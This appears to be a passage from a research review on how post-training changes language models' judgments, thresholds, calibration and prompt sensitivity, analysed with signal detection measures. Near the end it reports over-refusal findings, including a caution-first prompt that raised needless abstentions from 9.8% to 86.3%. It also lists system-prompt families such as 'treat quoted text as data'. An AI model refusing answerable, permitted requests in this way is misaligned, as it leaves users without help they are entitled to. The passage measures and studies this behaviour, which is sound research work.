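Laubrock tested this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and on their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Every text has a known right answer, and the model is given the whole text, so it doesn't need to recall any facts. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

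The study compared the model's own answer, scored by the log-odds of "AI" over "human", with the output of a linear probe. Laubrock trained this simple classifier to predict the author from the model's internal states, then tested it on texts not used in training. If the probe identifies the author correctly when the model's answer doesn't, the information is in the network but doesn't reach the answer.

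The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so these scores don't show any deep understanding of authorship. The models' answers were much worse than the probes, with many d′ values near zero and a good number negative.

Post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock gave each base model and its post-trained version the same plain prompt, and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six families was −0.34 (95% CI −0.56 to −0.11), though d′ barely changed in OLMo 2 (−0.10) and OLMo 3 Think (−0.06). In most cases where developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, d′ fell during instruction tuning and changed little in later stages.

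The average change in d′ is more robust than the individual results. With two more prompt wordings included, the mean change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three. Many models also gave the same reply to nearly every text, so the fall in d′ often reflects a change in the log-odds behind the replies that a user who saw only the replies would not have noticed. In the three comparisons where both versions varied their replies, d′ fell by 0.45 to 0.95.

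Placing 16 correctly labelled texts before each chat message partly restored discriminability. The Gemma 3 4B base model's d′ rose from −0.21 to +0.48, and its post-trained version's rose from −0.72 to −0.27. A prompt can therefore change discriminability as well as the threshold, though here the post-trained version still had a lower d′ than the base model.

### Reading a negation

On a different task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, using 748 matched pairs of true and false statements. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Yet several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

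| Model | d′, textbook authorship: base | Post-trained | d′, negated statements: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | (0.06) | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | (1.97) | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | (0.39) | 4.54 | 3.80 |

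The highest d′ measurable with 748 pairs is 4.54. The values in brackets are less reliable because those models put about a third or less of their probability on the two answer words.

The Apertus base model did worse than chance, plausibly because it ignored the word "not". Bokaro isn't in China, so a model that ignores the "not" will tend to call the statement false. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe tended to rank false negated statements as truer than true ones, as it would if the models' general representation of truth left out the "not". After instruction tuning, the same probe ranked the statements correctly.

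The difference between the two tasks may come from the training data. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in the instruction-tuning data for OLMo 2 and about a tenth of those for Apertus. Both collections contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a text was AI-written.

Laubrock tested this idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news text. The authorship labels were correct in one version and random in another.

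| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

After two thousand correct examples, the model was good at telling whether newspaper and textbook passages were written by AI, but worse than before at telling this for chat messages. The features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats, so the rule the model had learned tended to give the wrong answer on chats. Probes could still decode who wrote the chats about as well as before.

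This shows that a small amount of training data can determine which way a model's answers use the information it represents. It doesn't establish why the official post-training made the models worse at judging authorship. Training on ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, but it used only 2% of the original data and a lighter form of fine-tuning.

### Where the change sits in the network

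If post-training affected only the format of the reply, the change should be in the last layers, just before the output. Laubrock checked this in two ways.

Model stitching builds a hybrid out of two versions of a model, with the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. This is possible because the post-trained version started from the base model's weights, so the layers still fit together. The first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers turned out to matter a great deal for the textbook summaries:

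| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.59 |
| Instruction-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The hybrid's ability to judge authorship depended on its lower layers, even though most of its layers came from the other version. The result was similar for OLMo 2's early layers, while for negated statements the repair depended on the middle layers. But the last hybrid in the table did far worse than either of the versions it combined, so stitching itself affects performance. Stitching locates the weights responsible for the difference, but the computation may happen elsewhere.

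Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run one version of the model on a prompt, save its internal states at one layer for chosen tokens, and paste them into the other version as it processes the same prompt. If the second version then answers like the first, the pasted states account for the difference between their answers.

At layer 16, pasting the base model's states for the text into the instruction-tuned Apertus left d′ at −0.11. Pasting the base model's states for the question and answer cue that follow the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost exactly the base model's level. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions represented the text in nearly the same way but had extracted different information from it.

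The results are less clear in the lower layers. In Apertus, the states of the text carried part of the difference up to about layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the tuned model's states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. Instruction tuning had therefore changed how this model encodes a negated sentence. In three other models, the corresponding peak was between 19% and 45%.

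Laubrock sees partial support here for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Probes for authorship that worked on a base model's representation of a text mostly worked on the post-trained model's too, so much of the "knowledge" seems to stay in place. But post-training also changed early layers and made some judgments much better and others much worse. Whether fixing the model's handling of negation counts as a new capability or a new way to express an old one depends on definitions that Vergara-Browne and colleagues say are missing.

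### Could a misplaced threshold explain the gap?

A simpler explanation is that the model ranks the cases well, but its threshold is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make this case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

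Although the answers were identical, the log-odds of YES over NO were usually higher for valid conclusions, with a d′ of 1.72. But they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest produced a YES. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off of zero with one fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. Signal detection theory predicts nearly the same figure. With equal spreads and equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z. Here that is Φ(0.86), or about 0.81.

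A prompt could make the same correction. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples before each question, the average log-odds moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The ranking of the questions stayed largely the same. The prompt shifted the threshold a lot, but it used worked examples rather than a written instruction to be more careful.

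They also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy tended to be lower the further the log-odds were from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less.

According to Villuri and colleagues, preference training didn't cause the offset in the log-odds. The 0.6B base model's log-odds already averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the 4B base model had almost no offset. They could not determine whether post-training makes the offset worse in small models, because the base and tuned versions work best with different prompt formats.

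The threshold account fits this model well, but it can't explain Laubrock's results that fall below chance. A threshold divides a ranking in two, and moving it leaves the order of the cases as it was. When d′ is negative, the cases that should score high tend to score low, and every cut-off gives more false alarms than hits. Suppose someone moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two kinds of case in three models that gave nearly the same answer to everything:

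| Model and task | d′ of the answers | Accuracy as given | Accuracy with the threshold at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 1.72 | 50% | 81% |
| OLMo 2 base, negated statements | 0.80 | about 50% | 66% |
| Apertus base, negated statements | −0.88 | about 50% | 33% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from d′, assuming equal variance. Correcting the threshold would recover some of OLMo 2's missing accuracy, but a probe could separate the same statements perfectly. The same correction would make Apertus less accurate than it is now, when it calls nearly all of the statements false.

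A negative d′ can come from applying a rule that works on other material, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows the answer and reports the opposite. Most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of an AI, but the AI-written chat messages were less formal than the human-written ones. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but could not test this.

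Villuri and colleagues also found below-chance rankings. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model ranked almost every pair of cases backwards under one order of the options. They call this a grounding failure, meaning the model had attached its verdict to the wrong letter, and report that correcting the threshold did not help.

Anyone who finds that a model gives the same answer to everything should therefore check how well its log-odds rank the inputs before blaming the threshold. A different threshold will help if the ranking is good, but no instruction that only makes the model more or less cautious can fix a poor or reversed ranking.

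### How far does a stated base rate move the answer?

Laubrock also tested whether post-training changes how models respond to information that should shift their threshold. A sentence in the prompt told them that AI had written about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift for an ideal observer:

log-odds after reading = log-odds from the text + log-odds of the stated share

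The last term is −1.39 for a share of 20% and +1.39 for a share of 80%, which gives the expected shift of 2.77 for every text, whatever the text contains. Base models moved too little, and most post-trained models moved too much:

| Model | Shift, base | Shift, post-trained | Post-trained shift as a multiple of 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | 3.9 |
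| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.4 |

The base models covered between 6% and 51% of the ideal distance. Five of the six post-trained models overshot it, by an amount that depended on the wording. When the sentence gave the human share before the AI share, which conveys the same information, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2.

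A larger shift in log-odds after post-training doesn't by itself show that the model overreacts to base rates, because the overall scale of the log-odds may also have grown. Suppose a base model gives two texts log-odds of −0.2 and −0.6, and the base-rate sentence adds 0.5 to each. The first text becomes "AI" and the second stays "human". If every number is multiplied by five, the log-odds start at −1 and −3 and the sentence adds 2.5. The shift is five times as large, but still only the first text changes.

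Among texts by the same type of author, the log-odds varied more in the post-trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89, than in the base models, where it was 0.21 to 0.53. Laubrock therefore also divided each shift by this spread, which gave 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations for the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for the post-trained ones. On this measure, the base rate still gained influence in five of the six families, though by much less than the table suggests. The other word order was tested on only three families. With it, the relative influence rose clearly in Gemma 3 4B but did not rise in OLMo 2.

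Scale cannot explain everything, because the shift also became uneven. The sentence added nearly the same amount to every text in the base models, as Bayes' rule requires, but much more to some texts than to others in the post-trained models. Laubrock speculates that the post-trained models treat the stated share partly as a hint about which answer the prompt expects.

A large shift in log-odds also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Post-training raised Qwen3's log-odds shift from 1.40 to 3.67, but the average change in its criterion c fell from 1.73 to 0.07. This is probably because the post-trained model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either stated share, so c was already near its limit. Across all the models, c moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the right direction, and in the other 24 the model's answers hardly varied. A single sentence about base rates can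 therefore move the threshold of both base and post-trained models if their log-odds are close enough to zero for the answers to change.

### More extreme probabilities

The same stretching of the scale appears as overconfidence when researchers compare a model's probabilities with its accuracy. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gives to the option it chooses, minus its accuracy. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions and four open post-training recipes whose developers had released the intermediate checkpoints: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

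Overconfidence rose between instruction tuning and preference optimization in all four recipes, by 0.093 on average. Accuracy hardly changed (−0.005), so the rise came mostly from greater confidence. The four recipes are not fully independent, because their preference data come from only two lineages.

Moon found that preference optimization had mainly sharpened the probabilities, since most of the change disappeared under temperature scaling. This method, which Kumaran and colleagues also used, divides a model's scores by a constant. After this correction, the checkpoints from the two stages were about equally well calibrated, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

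Sharpening a model's probabilities matters to anyone who applies a fixed threshold to them. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.70, or a log-odds of 0.85. If training multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, the probability rises to 0.78. The answer would now pass a threshold of 0.75, although it is no more likely to be correct.

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, compared pre-trained models directly with their instruction-tuned versions. They wanted to see whether open models could match Jev, the closed model that returns probabilities instead of text, and read each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. On 2,352 questions with the same plain prompt, confidence exceeded accuracy by these amounts:

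| Model | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.6 points | +14.7 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.3 points | +23.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.2 points | +0.8 points |

The two Gemma models went from well calibrated to strongly overconfident, while Qwen3.5-4B moved in the opposite direction. The Qwen result is somewhat uncertain because, with this prompt, the tuned model put only 30% of its probability on the answer letters. Still, it suggests that post-training doesn't always produce overconfidence. The comparison covers all the training between each model's two versions, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

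Instruction tuning made all three models better at the task overall, including the two that became overconfident. But for the tuned Gemma 4 31B with its usual chat prompt, Geuter and colleagues had to divide the scores on yes/no questions by 7.2 to match confidence to accuracy. That correction lowers a raw probability of 99% to about 65%, so a developer who accepted every answer above a raw 90% would accept many that were little better than a guess.

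## How is prompt sensitivity measured?

When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI-written texts, the models' log-odds moved, as they should have. But the size of the shift also depended on which share came first in the prompt, which should have made no difference.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Responsiveness is how much the model's behaviour changes when the meaning of an instruction changes. Users want low sensitivity and high responsiveness, but the literature often doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

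### Rewording an instruction or changing it

In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same questions and are told to answer only if their confidence is above a stated threshold. The instruction has two wordings, each used with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The table gives the share of questions each model answers.

| Model | Wording | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80% | 78% |
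| A | Second | 45% | 44% |
| B | First | 80% | 45% |
| B | Second | 78% | 43% |

Rewording the instruction changes model A's coverage by about 35 points, while raising the threshold changes it by 1 or 2. Model B shows the reverse pattern. Someone who tested model A with the first wording at a 50% threshold and the second wording at a 90% threshold would see coverage fall from 80% to 44%, and might wrongly conclude that the model follows thresholds well.

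The opposite mistake is to count a correct response as instability. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports this error in a withdrawn version of its own benchmark. One of the wordings reversed the meaning of the answers, so models that correctly switched their answers looked inconsistent. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a corpus, published by Ceron and colleagues in 2024, that contains political statements and separates paraphrases of them from edits that reverse their meaning. A model with a stable opinion should give the same answer to a paraphrase and the opposite answer to a reversal.

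Deciding when two prompts mean the same thing is harder. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. This works for tests of accuracy but not for decision thresholds. "Answer the question" and "answer the question if you can" have the same correct answer but call for different amounts of caution. Even "factually correct" and "accurate" might set different thresholds, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge about two of their own wordings.

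*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measures the effects of prompt wording and participant design on the same scale. Language models played the participants in behavioural experiments, and the study compared three wordings of one participant design with four different designs. DeepSeek V3.2's scores on one experiment ranged over 13.3 points across wordings and 24.4 across designs. Mistral Nemo's scores on another ranged over 2.4 points across wordings and 3.2 across designs. The Mistral Nemo result is weak evidence that design mattered more than wording, because a range over four conditions is about 1.2 times as wide as a range over three even if all the differences are noise.

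### Scores based on accuracy

An early and influential measure is the spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined as the gap between the best and worst prompts. If A_i is the accuracy under prompt i,

spread = max A_i − min A_i

FormatSpread measures prompt sensitivity by changing only a prompt's formatting, such as capital letters, separators and spaces. It uses half of its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. Across 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy between the two was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned models still had substantial spreads.

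The spread depends on how many prompts researchers try. If accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points and follows a normal curve, the expected spread is about 9 points with 10 prompts and 15 with 100. Sclar and colleagues sampled 10 formats per task for their main comparison, and so call their results a lower bound. The standard deviation across prompts doesn't have this problem:

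SD = √[Σ (A_i − mean accuracy)² / n]

Researchers who only want to know which model is best can instead check whether the prompts rank the models in the same order. For two prompts and K models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / [K(K² − 1)]

where d_k is the difference between model k's two ranks. The usual score is the mean of ρ over all pairs of prompts. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so a small set of similar models can produce a low score from tiny changes in accuracy.

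### Scores based on individual answers

All of these scores can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model sees two unsafe requests and two safe ones under four wordings of the same safety instruction:

| Request | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, first | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Unsafe, second | refuse | comply | refuse | comply |
| Safe, first | refuse | comply | refuse | comply |
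| Safe, second | comply | comply | comply | comply |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The spread and standard deviation are both zero, even though half of the requests get different replies depending on the wording. Output consistency, the share of requests that get the same reply under every wording, is 50%.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two further scores. Let p(k|x) be the probability that the model gives item x the label k, averaged over the rewordings, and let K be the number of labels. Their sensitivity score is the entropy of these averages, divided by its maximum:

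S(x) = −Σ_k p(k|x) ln p(k|x) / ln K

A request that the model always refuses scores 0, and one that it refuses half the time scores 1. The average in the example is therefore 0.5. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But a model that gave "refuse" and "comply" equal probability under every wording would also score 1, even though the wording had no effect. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

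Their consistency score compares two items, x and x′, that have the same correct label:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_k |p(k|x) − p(k|x′)|

The model always refuses the first unsafe request and refuses the second one half the time, so their consistency is 0.5. Averaging over all pairs, including each item paired with itself as in the published formula, gives 0.75 for both the unsafe and the safe requests. High consistency with some sensitivity suggests that rewording causes similar errors throughout a class, which a better prompt might fix. Low consistency suggests that the model has trouble with the task itself.

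In tests with 30 rewordings, describing each label in detail cut Mixtral's sensitivity score on one task from 0.203 to 0.013 and improved its accuracy. On another task, the same strategy raised Llama 3's score from 0.018 to 0.058 and reduced its accuracy.

PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses correctness instead of labels. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the formula. If Y_i is 1 when the answer under prompt i is right and 0 when it is wrong, an item's score is

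S = Σ |Y_i − Y_j| / (number of pairs of prompts)

with the sum over all pairs. Each of the two unstable requests is right under two wordings and wrong under two, so four of its six pairs disagree and it scores 0.67. The average over the four requests is 0.33. The score's nominal maximum of 1 is out of reach with more than two prompts. With 12 prompts, the highest possible value is 36/66, or 0.55.

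Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into two parts. The first comes from some items being harder than others, and the second comes from the model getting the same item right under one prompt and wrong under another. In the example, the second part is two thirds of the total. This share can be high even if the model rarely errs, because there is little variance between items when nearly all of them are easy.

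Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that most prompts help on some examples and hurt on others. On average, this interaction between prompt and example accounted for 54% of the variability in performance on individual examples. A shift in the threshold would also produce this pattern. In the example above, wordings 1 and 3 make the model more likely to refuse, which corrects one answer but makes another wrong.

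### Scores based on the network's computation

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability that doesn't show up in the answers. They masked words in a question and recorded v, the log-odds of the correct answer against everything else. The interaction between two words is the part of v that appears only when both are visible. In the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, it is

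I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

Larger groups of words have interactions of their own. The interaction-based score, IPS, keeps those that are large under at least one of two prompts and averages their relative change:

IPS = average of |I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2]

Here I and I′ are the same interaction under the two prompts. An unchanged interaction contributes 0, one that doubles contributes 0.67, and one that changes sign contributes 2, the maximum.

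Across 50 open models, the score ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A single interaction contributes 1.27 when it changes by a factor of about 4.5, so even the most stable model seems to process a question quite differently when only the formatting changes. In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. However, the relative scale magnifies small effects, since a drop from 0.12 to 0.04 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.3.

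Almost all the instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base models. Larger models and models given worked examples in the prompt also scored lower. Qin and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with less consistent outputs, which suggests that the instability inside the model matters for its answers.

IPS is a poor measure of threshold shifts, though. If a new wording adds the same amount to v whichever words are visible, that amount cancels in the formula for I, where it is added twice and subtracted twice. The wording could thus change many of the model's decisions without changing any interaction.

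Liu and Chu started instead from the internal state h at some layer. If two prompts with the same meaning produce states that differ by Δh, a first-order approximation gives

|Δ log p(answer)| ≤ ‖gradient of log p(answer) with respect to h‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor measures how strongly the answer's probability depends on the state, and the second measures how far apart the two states are. If the approximation holds, a small product would guarantee nearly equal probabilities. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, though not enough to keep the product small. Within a model family, models with a larger average bound also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore.

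To test whether the distance matters, Liu and Chu copied the states from one prompt into the model's run on the other. In Qwen1.5-4B, copying the states three quarters of the way through the network reduced the average gap in the correct answer's log probability from 2.49 to 0.73, or from a 12-fold difference in probability to about a twofold one. A reduction is expected, because the later layers tend to differ less when they start from the same states. Liu and Chu tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

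The bound applies to the log probability of one answer, but a decision depends on the log-odds between two. If a rewording makes both "Yes" and "No" twice as likely and other replies less likely, both log probabilities change but the decision stays the same.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, September 2025) argued that researchers had created much of the reported prompt sensitivity themselves. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the models in two ways.

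In the first, customary way, they compared the probabilities of the answer options for multiple-choice questions and used fixed rules to extract the answer from the text for most of the open questions. Both methods can fail when a new template changes the form of the reply. For example, if a model is about to write "The correct option is B", the probability that its next word is "B" is a poor measure of its choice. In the second way, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply was right.

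The difference was dramatic for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with the customary scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

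The rankings also became more stable, though by very different amounts. People also graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and the last column gives the share of questions answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12.

| Benchmark | Mean rank correlation, customary scoring | Mean rank correlation, model as judge | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
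|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models, and those for MATH cover all seven. The MATH results are good evidence for Hua and colleagues' argument, because the usual scoring for MATH already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and the two methods agree on it.

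But even when people graded the answers, 27% of the questions across all six benchmarks were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was almost half. Average accuracy can stay stable because these changes cancel out, so a stable average doesn't mean that a particular decision is reliable.

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which examines psychological tests given to language models, accepts part of the argument. It cites evidence that prompts forcing a choice between fixed options produce different answers from prompts that allow a free reply.

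Other studies from 2026 still find large effects. Romanou and colleagues changed benchmark questions in many small ways and measured how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each type. These are average falls in percentage points over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, altered spacing and similar edits | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
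| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Apart from GPT-5, the models were robust to paraphrases, so these results contradict Hua and colleagues less than they first seem to. Typos, missing words and altered spacing caused most of the performance loss. Such edits leave the correct answer unchanged but can make a question harder to read. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

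A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. But for mild changes, such as extra spaces around punctuation, the rank correlation with the original order stayed around 0.9.

Bellibatlu and colleagues took up a question that Hua and colleagues' method leaves open, namely how stable the judges are. They gave 25 models four kinds of judging task, with two wordings of each instruction. To remove random variation, they also repeated each prompt unchanged and computed

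effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true. The effects for the other two tasks were smaller. The fixed answer labels make it unlikely that loose matching caused these differences. However, a very erratic judge can appear barely affected by wording because its agreement is already low when the same prompt is repeated. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, agreed with itself on 67% of repeated coherence ratings and 62% of reworded ones, a drop of only 5 points. The researchers therefore did not interpret results where agreement between repeats was below 90%.

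These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare. The prompt's wording can matter more when a judge has no correct answer to compare a statement with. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports that paraphrased instructions changed judges' verdicts and sometimes reversed the ranking of models. The judges' verdicts varied more than those of the study's human annotators.

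*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) found that reordering the sentences in a prompt lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95%. This is a much milder effect than the paper's statement that medical models "often break down" under reordering suggests. The test used only 100 samples for each type of change and older models such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. It is also unclear whether a "valid" response had to be medically correct. In one example, a model switched from a correct diagnosis of chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

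### What the scores miss about thresholds

A stable accuracy score leaves open whether the threshold moved. Suppose a model judges equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests under three wordings of an instruction:

| Wording | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 98% | 38% | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |

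The spread in accuracy is zero, so accuracy doesn't reveal two changes that a safety team would care about. Compared with wording 1, wording 2 makes the model much less ready to refuse but doesn't change its discriminability, which is how well it separates the two kinds of request. Wording 3 makes the model readier to refuse and also increases its discriminability.

Accuracy can also rise when only the threshold has moved. If 80% of the requests were unsafe, accuracy would be 74% with wording 2 and 86% with wording 1, although d′ is the same for both. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates damage to buildings, warns that when many of the test cases show severe damage, a lower criterion can improve accuracy even if the model has become no better, or even worse, at recognising severe damage.

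Output consistency and PromptSensiScore detect answers that change in opposite directions, but they don't record the direction of each change. Suppose a rewording turns 20 refusals of unsafe requests into compliance and 20 cases of compliance with unsafe requests into refusals. The hit rate stays the same, and so does c if the replies to safe requests don't change. If the rewording instead turned 40 refusals of unsafe requests into compliance, output consistency and PromptSensiScore would change by the same amount as in the first case, but c would rise. Errica and colleagues' sensitivity score has the same limitation.

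A model that refuses everything appears perfectly stable on any score based only on its replies, even if rewording changes its log-odds greatly. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, alongside the raw figures.

To see how a prompt's wording affects the threshold, researchers have to compute hits and false alarms separately for each prompt, then report both d′ and c. Gupta and Tanwisuth do this for refusals, adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests to avoid rates of exactly 0 or 1. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses the same correction and counts a change as a pure criterion shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. With 100 cases of each kind, chance alone can easily move d′ by 0.2, so this rule needs a much larger test set to be reliable.

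## Which instructions make a model more or less cautious?

Most instructions about caution, such as "be safety-first" or "just carry it out", specify which way the threshold should move but not by how much, so nobody can work out exactly where it should be. Researchers can still check which way the criterion (c) moved and whether discriminability (d′) changed too.

To show that an instruction improves a model's judgement, a test needs both cases that call for caution and cases that don't. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that robot-control models abstained much more often when the prompt presented abstaining as acceptable, though many failures remained. More abstentions alone can't show better judgement, because some may be needless. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that a caution-first prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's needless abstentions from 9.8% to 86.3% in a test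 of 51 cases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small test with both kinds of case, in which an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined, but also led both models to decline 10% of the answerable ones.

### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a far larger test, with 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family sets a different priority:

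- answer directly
- refuse harmful requests
- ask when something is unclear
- answer only with enough evidence
- follow higher-ranking instructions
- treat quoted text as data
- offer a safe alternative
- process a text without obeying it

Every prompt family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only names the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt adds conditions for applying that priority, and a prompt at the third level also covers what to do when the main rule doesn't fit.

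Ten open models received 850 requests with each prompt, 600 of them unsafe and 250 safe. Three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received much smaller samples. A lower c again means a model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

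| Factor | Partial eta squared for c | Partial eta squared for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .942 | .914 |
| Kind of prompt | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 |

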